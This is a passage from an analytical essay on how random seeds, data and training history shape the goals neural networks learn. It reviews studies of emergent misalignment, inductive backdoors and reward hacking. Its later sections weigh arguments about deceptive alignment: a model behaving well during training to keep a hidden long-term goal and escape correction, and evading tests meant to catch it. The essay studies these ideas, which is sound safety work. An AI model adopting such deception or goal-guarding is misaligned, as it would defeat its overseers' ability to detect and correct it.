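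Brown and Young trained each agent once, so no training history was repeated with a different seed. They argue that the many closely related histories serve a similar purpose. The table gives a rough limit on the seed's effect, because scores fitted to each agent include the peculiarities of its run and the forecast cannot. The gap between the fitted scores and the forecast is 0.06, and part of it must come from the method's simplifications, so the seed can account for at most 0.06 on average. But an average could hide a few agents with very different preferences, and repeated runs would be needed to measure how often a given history produces them.

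Brown and Young also found that shape usually influenced their agents more than colour, the opposite of what the yellow gem result first suggested. Their network, images and objects all differed from those in the earlier studies, so neither result is a general rule about what agents learn.

### Counting runs instead of episodes

As with the image generators, more tests of one trained agent do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the seed. The average of a measurement over R runs, with E episodes each, has a variance of

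σ_run²/R + σ_episode²/(RE),

where σ_run is the standard deviation between runs and σ_episode the standard deviation between episodes within a run. More episodes reduce only the second term.

Suppose half of all runs produce agents that choose a line 80% of the time, and the other half produce agents that choose it 20% of the time. The standard deviation between runs is then 30 percentage points. With three runs of 1,000 episodes each, the standard error of the estimated average is about 17 points, and increasing to a million episodes per run would barely change it. Increasing to 100 runs would reduce it to 3 points.

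The same problem affects comparisons between training methods. Suppose a new method reduces harmful behaviour by 12 points with one seed and 6 with another, but increases it by 6 with a third. The average reduction is 4 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from an increase of about 19 points to a reduction of about 27. Treating thousands of episodes from these three runs as independent would make the interval far narrower, and could make the method appear to work when the data don't show whether it helps or harms.

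### Narrow fine-tuning and broad behaviour

Experiments on language models offer some evidence that the random seed can determine how far a learned rule generalises. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on examples that linked codes in the prompt to different behaviours according to a hidden rule. With some seeds, the model's accuracy on unseen codes rose from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data, while with others it stayed near chance. The training loss fell smoothly in both groups and did not distinguish them.

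All these runs started from the same pretrained model, so differences in pretraining cannot explain the split. But the runs don't isolate the effect of gradient noise, because a fine-tuning seed can set the starting values of newly added parameters as well as the data order. The task was also unusual, and the model either found the rule or missed it, which makes a sharp split more likely.

Results differ for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, leads it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to find a training run whose model learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice using different learning rate schedules. Some schedules lowered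 the rate smoothly, some restarted it partway through, and others raised and lowered it repeatedly.

Among pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score, the largest difference in score on 320 questions about harmful subjects was 1.5 points out of 100. Training loss predicted the score well, with a correlation of 0.84. Changing the path of training therefore made little difference to average behaviour.

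On a smaller set of 24 questions, the largest difference was 16 points. The runs probably did differ on these questions, because every run answered the same 24 questions 100 times each, and randomness in sampling answers should shift a run's average by only about one point. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the small number of questions. Such differences largely cancelled out over a larger set. The experiment covers one model and one dataset, and it varied the schedule instead of the seed or batch size, so it is only indirect evidence about gradient noise.

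Changing the data had a much larger effect. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that returned the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as answers to people asking for help. Across the models and datasets they tested, the code version produced an average of 52.5% less misalignment than the advice version. The rewriting was meant to preserve the content, but it can change the wording as well as the format.

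One study suggests that harmful behaviour spreads mostly to prompts that the original model represents similarly to the training data. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the centre of the training examples in the model's internal activations. Prompts further away later produced less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated the correlations from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the variation, so forecasts for single prompts would be less accurate.

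The data also affected the internal change behind the behaviour. Other researchers had found that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets shifted in nearly the same internal direction. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between models trained on medical and financial advice, but only −0.04 between those trained on medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made its answers more harmful.

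### Reward models that agree until someone uses them

Randomness can also enter through the reward. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that learns from human judgements to score answers. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar test data could give very different scores once developers used them to train a language model or select its answers. Raising answers' scores under one reward model did not reliably raise them under another trained on the same data.

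Selection makes such disagreements larger. Suppose two reward models each score an answer as the sum of a shared judgement with a variance of 1 and a separate error with a variance of 0.25. Their scores have a correlation of 0.8 and the same average. If a developer generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score from the first model, that answer scores about 1.97 on average from the first model but only 1.58 from the second. The gap arises because an answer is more likely to be kept when the first model's error raises its score. Training against the first model can widen the gap by producing answers unlike any in either reward model's training data.

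Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining several reward models reduced reward hacking, and did so more when the models had different pretraining seeds than when only their fine-tuning seeds differed. But some errors remained because all the reward models shared them. Averaging over seeds can remove errors that vary between runs, but not those that come from the data or the method.

The random seed used to train a reward model affects the objective of the model trained with it. Repeating only the second model's training with new seeds would miss this source of variation, because every run would use the same reward model.

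### Where the data leave a tie

These experiments suggest that data and training history usually determine which goals are likely, while the seed matters most when two goals are almost equally easy to learn. In CoinRun, running right was apparently much easier to learn than recognising the coin, and agents with different seeds behaved alike. In the maze with black backgrounds, the red and green channels were almost equally useful for finding the yellow line, and some agents relied on red while others relied on green.

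If a training recipe leads to one goal with probability p and to another otherwise, the best forecast of a single run from the recipe alone is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. That forecast is nearly always right at p = 0.98 but no better than a coin toss at p = 0.5, though the share of runs with each goal may still be easy to predict. Changing the data can change p a lot, as placing the coins randomly did, and so can changing the training order when successive goals share features. None of the experiments here measures how much of the remaining uncertainty comes from gradient noise and how much from the initial weights.

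## What the evidence implies for arguments about the goals of advanced AI

Several well-known arguments about the goals of future AI systems depend on which solution training reaches when several perform equally well. Nobody can yet test these arguments on the systems they describe, but researchers can compare their premises with the behavior of smaller networks. Most of the arguments rely on a premise about the order in which a model learns things or about which solutions are common, and few rely on one about gradient noise itself.

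### High and low path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, describe two extremes of path dependence. When it is high, what a network learns early varies between runs and largely determines the final model. When it is low, runs produce similar final models regardless of what they learn first, and late training often replaces the mechanisms that formed early on. They are mostly agnostic about which extreme is closer to the truth, but the two have different practical consequences.

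| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a half-trained model | The findings probably still hold at the end | Late changes may invalidate the findings |
| Intervening early in training | The effect can last | The effect may disappear |
| Two laboratories with slightly different procedures | Their models may generalise differently | Their models probably generalise alike |
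| Predicting the result from a general principle, such as simplicity | Hard, because the order of learning matters | Possible, at least roughly |

The table is based on the assumption that a model's early state is most useful for predicting its final state when other runs are least useful. Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that such properties go together but leave the question open, and experiments suggest that one can occur without the other. In Juneja and colleagues' work on BERT, models near the centre of a group moved closer to it, so a model's early state was informative even though another run might have ended in the other group. In Betley and colleagues' experiment with hidden codes, by contrast, the training loss did not predict which seeds would succeed.

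Repeating a training recipe with new seeds also gives little evidence of how much two laboratories' models would differ. The accuracy of Das and colleagues' image classifiers barely varied between seeds at a given scale of initial weights, but it varied greatly between scales. A laboratory that measured only the spread between seeds would have concluded that its results were very stable.

Readers of Hebbar and Hubinger's post objected that path dependence probably varies between training processes. The experiments described earlier support this. For instance, Hu and colleagues removed the forks in their addition network by changing the training setup. Developers may therefore have some choice about how path-dependent their training is.

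### Deception when the path matters

A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because this helps it pursue a different goal later. Hubinger (2022) argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that training will probably produce such models by default, whether path dependence is high or low. He assumes that the training tasks are varied and difficult enough that a model can do well only by fully understanding what its developers want, and that the model eventually learns it is in training.

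Three kinds of model would then perform equally well. An internally aligned model has the developers' objective as its own goal. A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what the developers want and do it. A deceptively aligned model has some other goal and behaves well because doing so serves that goal.

Hubinger describes how a model is likely to develop if path dependence is high. It first learns proxies for the objective, such as moving right in CoinRun. Training then improves its proxies and its knowledge of the world together, since each brings diminishing returns. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, an earlier essay, gives the example of a proxy that agrees with the objective in 99% of cases, so that correcting it further brings only about a hundredth of the original benefit. The model therefore probably learns how its training works before its proxies are perfect.

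Once a model has learned more about the training objective than its goals reflect, SGD can improve its performance by connecting its actions to that knowledge. SGD could replace the model's proxies with the goal of doing what the developers want. Hubinger expects this to take many corrections, and compares the model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which may not be its mother. He argues that it is easier to make a proxy long-term. For example, a model that values coins at any future time has a reason to behave well until training ends. Its performance then no longer depends on what it values, so the gradient stops changing its goal.

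This argument depends on the order in which a model learns things and on its early goals persisting, and it would work just as well without gradient noise. If every run learned things in this order, every run would become deceptive, so outcomes would vary little between runs even though the training path had determined them.

Some evidence supports the premise that early goals last. Brown and Young's maze agents kept values from their first stage of training after a second stage with a different goal. But those agents did not know they were in training, and the experiment did not test whether SGD turns a short-term goal into a long-term one. Hubinger's own evidence for path dependence includes BERT models that generalised differently after fine-tuning on the same data, and reinforcement learning runs, some of which learned almost nothing. The failed runs show a difference in skill, which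 is weak evidence about goals.

### Whether SGD can get there in small steps

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) questions whether SGD would turn a model's short-term goal into a long-term one. SGD follows the slope of the loss, so it will extend a goal further into the future only if a slight extension already improves performance.

Suppose a model can get one coin now by misbehaving, or behave well and get 100 coins after training. Let w be the value it places on a later coin relative to a present one. If it always takes the option it values more, it behaves well only when 100w is greater than 1. At w = 0, a tiny increase in w doesn't change its behavior, so the gradient is zero. Minibatch noise cannot change w either, because such an increase doesn't affect the loss on any training example.

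The result is different if the model chooses partly at random and behaves well with probability 1/(1 + e^(1 − 100w)). This probability is 27% at w = 0, 29% at w = 0.001 and 98% at w = 0.05, so SGD has a gradient to follow. Carlsmith's objection is therefore strong for abrupt choices and weaker for gradual ones. Even with gradual choices, the model must already be reasoning about what happens after training. Carlsmith adds that the change is even harder if SGD must build that reasoning at the same time, though he does not rule it out.

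A long-term goal might also arise for reasons unrelated to deception and only later give the model a motive to deceive. SGD would then not need to find deception by following a gradient. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but considers the origin of the long-term goal a weak point. Developers could train against such goals before the model understands its situation, but they might overlook some of the relevant goals or misjudge when that understanding arrives. A model trained on a large amount of text may be close to understanding its situation from the start.

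If SGD instead has to change the model's goal to get the highest reward, the result depends largely on which high-reward goal is closest to the current one. Many long-term goals would motivate deception, so one of them may be close. But training has also been moving the model towards the intended goal. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, and it has learned to value all round gold objects in the current episode. Narrowing that goal to coins could be as small a change as extending it to value round gold objects forever. No experiment described here measures such distances.

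The path matters only if the order of learning has a lasting effect. Carlsmith also considers direct competition, in which SGD favours one kind of model and always reaches it given enough training. SGD might turn a deceptive model into one that just seeks reward in the current episode, because that takes less reasoning, or it might do the reverse, because a deceptive model can have a simpler goal.

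Experiments with small networks suggest that direct competition between solutions is often incomplete. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, plain SGD stayed near the bad starting weights, but adding either momentum or data augmentation with weight decay largely removed the effect of those weights. Training can also move very slowly along a set of equally good solutions, as in the identity task, so it may end before reaching a favoured solution even if a path to it exists.

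### Deception when only the result matters

For low path dependence, Hubinger compares finished models by simplicity and speed. Simplicity is the length of the code that specifies a model's algorithm, and speed is how little computation it takes to produce an answer. He divides each model into knowledge of the world, a planning procedure and a goal. The models need about the same knowledge and planning, so he compares only their goals. An aligned model's weights must specify the developers' objective, or at least a reliable way to find it. A deceptive model's goal can be as simple as collecting coins forever, however complicated the developers' objective is.

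If the intended goal takes 50 bits to specify and the deceptive one takes 10, and each extra bit halves the probability, the deceptive goal is about 10¹² times as likely. This calculation leaves out the reasoning that connects the goal to good behaviour. A deceptive model has to work out that it should cooperate for now, which Carlsmith notes can require extra code as well as extra time. He also complains that people are often vague about what simplicity means and how SGD is supposed to select for it.

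Hubinger accepts that deceptive models are slower because they do extra reasoning, but he doubts that a preference for speed will prevent deception. In a translation experiment, the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data, which he takes as evidence that selecting for speed harms performance. This evidence is indirect, because a network's size is only a loose measure of how much reasoning it does.

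The free-energy formula from singular learning theory, nL + λ log n, makes one version of the simplicity argument precise. If a deceptive solution had the same loss L as an honest one but a complexity λ lower by 5, then with a million training examples the Bayesian posterior would favour it by a factor of about 10³⁰. But this advantage would disappear if occasional mistakes raised the deceptive solution's average loss by just 0.00007. The argument therefore requires deceptive and honest models to have almost the same loss. It also requires SGD to resemble a posterior sampler, and λ to be lower for deceptive solutions, which the studies described here did not measure.

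Hubinger cites Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with random sampling as evidence for low path dependence. That comparison was based on the labels that networks from each method gave to familiar images. Honest and deceptive models are assumed to behave identically on familiar inputs, so agreement between the two methods on those inputs cannot show which kind of model SGD would select.

### Counting goals

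Much of the case for expecting deception is that many goals could lead to it. A non-deceptive model needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward, whereas a deceptive one can have almost any long-term goal. Carlsmith distinguishes a strict version of this argument, in which SGD is therefore likely to select a deceptive model, from a hazy one. The hazy version is only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a deceptive model, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to dismiss it.

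Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs, and nearly all functions that fit the examples give wrong answers to most of the other pairs, but the network still learned to add new pairs.

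They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to favour any. The probability of deception depends on how likely each goal is, as well as on how many goals lead to deception. Suppose 1,000 goals lead to deception and one does not. If all are equally likely, the probability of deception is 99.9%. If the honest goal is 10,000 times as likely as each of the others, the probability is about 9%.

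Hubinger and others replied in the comments on the essay that one should count parameter settings or programs instead of functions. As in the 27-setting model described earlier, counting settings favours simple functions, so it can predict that networks generalise. In this form, the counting argument and the simplicity argument are nearly the same, because a shorter specification leaves more bits free to take any value.

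This answer supports counting as a method, but it does not show that deception is likely. Showing that would require comparing the settings that implement honest and deceptive models in a real network, weighting each by how likely training is to reach it. Madhow and Wang's theorem about the volume of good settings concerns errors on inputs like the training data, so it does not provide this comparison.

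Critics of the counting argument also point out that placing the coin randomly in a small share of levels largely corrected the CoinRun agents' behavior, although countless other goals still fitted the training data. A defender can fairly reply that those agents could not deceive anyone, whereas a model capable of deception could perform well on the modified levels with almost any long-term goal. The experiment is evidence against a general claim that training cannot shape goals, but much weaker evidence about models that understand their training.

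*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares estimating the share of dangerous goals to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are uniformly random, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is, and 1/4 if its midpoint is. The share of dangerous goals likewise depends on how training selects goals.

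One commenter objected that almost any reasonable way of choosing goals would give friendly ones a tiny share. The post's author replied that only a tiny fraction of possible DNA sequences for organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. A process that strongly selects for a rare property can make it common. The author still accepts that counting possibilities provides some evidence, but gives it less weight the further those possibilities are from the details of real training.

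Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous deception at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting the counting argument removes one reason for a high estimate, but does not justify one this low. They also argue that networks favour shallow computation and outputs that change little when the input does, whereas deception involves chains of reasoning and abrupt changes of behaviour in response to subtle cues. But in an earlier review of 16 papers on inductive bias, Pope (2022) found it very hard to express tendencies such as deception in terms of the biases that researchers can measure. The evidence for a very low probability is therefore not much better than the evidence for a high one, and the hazy argument remains a reason not to dismiss the possibility of deception.

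### Whether the goals would be random

Some people go further and claim that a capable system's goals would be random. They argue that any sufficiently capable model, whatever its goal, will seek high reward during training to prevent training from changing that goal. The goal would then have no effect on the reward, so the gradient could not shape it, and training would select only for ability.

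A parameter whose gradient is zero keeps its current value rather than becoming random. In the simplest cow-and-grass model, the difference between θ₁ and θ₂ stays at its starting value throughout training. Similarly, a goal that stopped affecting the loss would stay as earlier training had left it, as Hubinger expects. Brown and Young could predict much of what their agents preferred from the agents' training history, so the goal that earlier training leaves need not be arbitrary.

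Gradient noise would not randomise a goal that has no effect on any training example's loss, because there is no minibatch noise in weight directions that change only the goal. Noise could change the goal only if the weights that encode it also affect performance in some other way. The goal might then vary randomly between runs, but it could also drift systematically, as in the experiments on sets of equally good solutions.

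Weight decay would continue to shrink the goal's weights even without a gradient. With an average learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, which are plausible values for a language model, a weight with no gradient shrinks to about 5% of its size in 100,000 steps. The goal would probably fade unless its weights also did something useful, or shrinking them began to hurt the model's performance. Weight decay might therefore favour goals that need only small weights, or goals that share weights with the model's abilities.

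The claim could still hold in part if later training replaced the model's planning mechanisms and stored its goals elsewhere. An early goal might then disappear even if the model tried to protect it. The new goal would depend on the biases of late training, which developers may not know even if those biases aren't random.

A weaker version of the claim is that developers cannot choose the goal. This is compatible with everything known about implicit bias, but the experiments on simple agents suggest that it is too strong for models that do not yet understand their training. In those experiments, changing a small share of the training levels often changed what the agents pursued.

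### Agreement between runs is not safety

Even if every run of a training recipe produced the same goal, researchers would still need to know which goal it was. Hubinger gives the example of a classifier trained on two shapes that always have different colours. When the colours are swapped, it classifies by colour every time, even if its developers intended it to classify by shape. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents also behaved alike across seeds, and ran past the coin. Hubinger concludes that if path dependence is low, nearly every run would be deceptive.

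Low spread across training runs makes a test of one model more informative about the next. Suppose a training recipe has a 90% chance of producing a safe model, and a perfect test shows that one of its models is safe. If all runs of the recipe share the same outcome, a retrained model is certain to be safe, but if runs vary independently, its chance of being safe is still 90%. High spread therefore weakens any argument that a new model is safe because its predecessor was.

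Researchers can test a finished model even when results vary widely between training runs. Copies of its weights have the same goals, even if another run might have produced different ones. A successor that continues training from those weights may also inherit more from the model than a successor trained from scratch would, since the copies that Frankle and colleagues made later in training ended in the same connected region. But those copies still disagreed on individual images, so the successor would need its own tests.

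Finding a test that a deceptive model cannot recognise is harder. Hubinger suggests giving models apparent opportunities to misbehave, and expects this to catch some early deceptive models but not more capable ones. He also warns that training a model out of the behaviour that revealed its deception may only make it more cautious. Good behaviour on the same test afterwards would therefore be weak evidence that its goal had changed.

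With a reliable test for deception, variation between runs could be useful. If training favours deception by 10 bits, in Hubinger's terms, and runs vary independently, about one run in 1,000 would avoid it, so developers could in principle repeat training until a model passed. At 10,000 bits, no feasible number of runs would be enough, and developers would have to change the training process.
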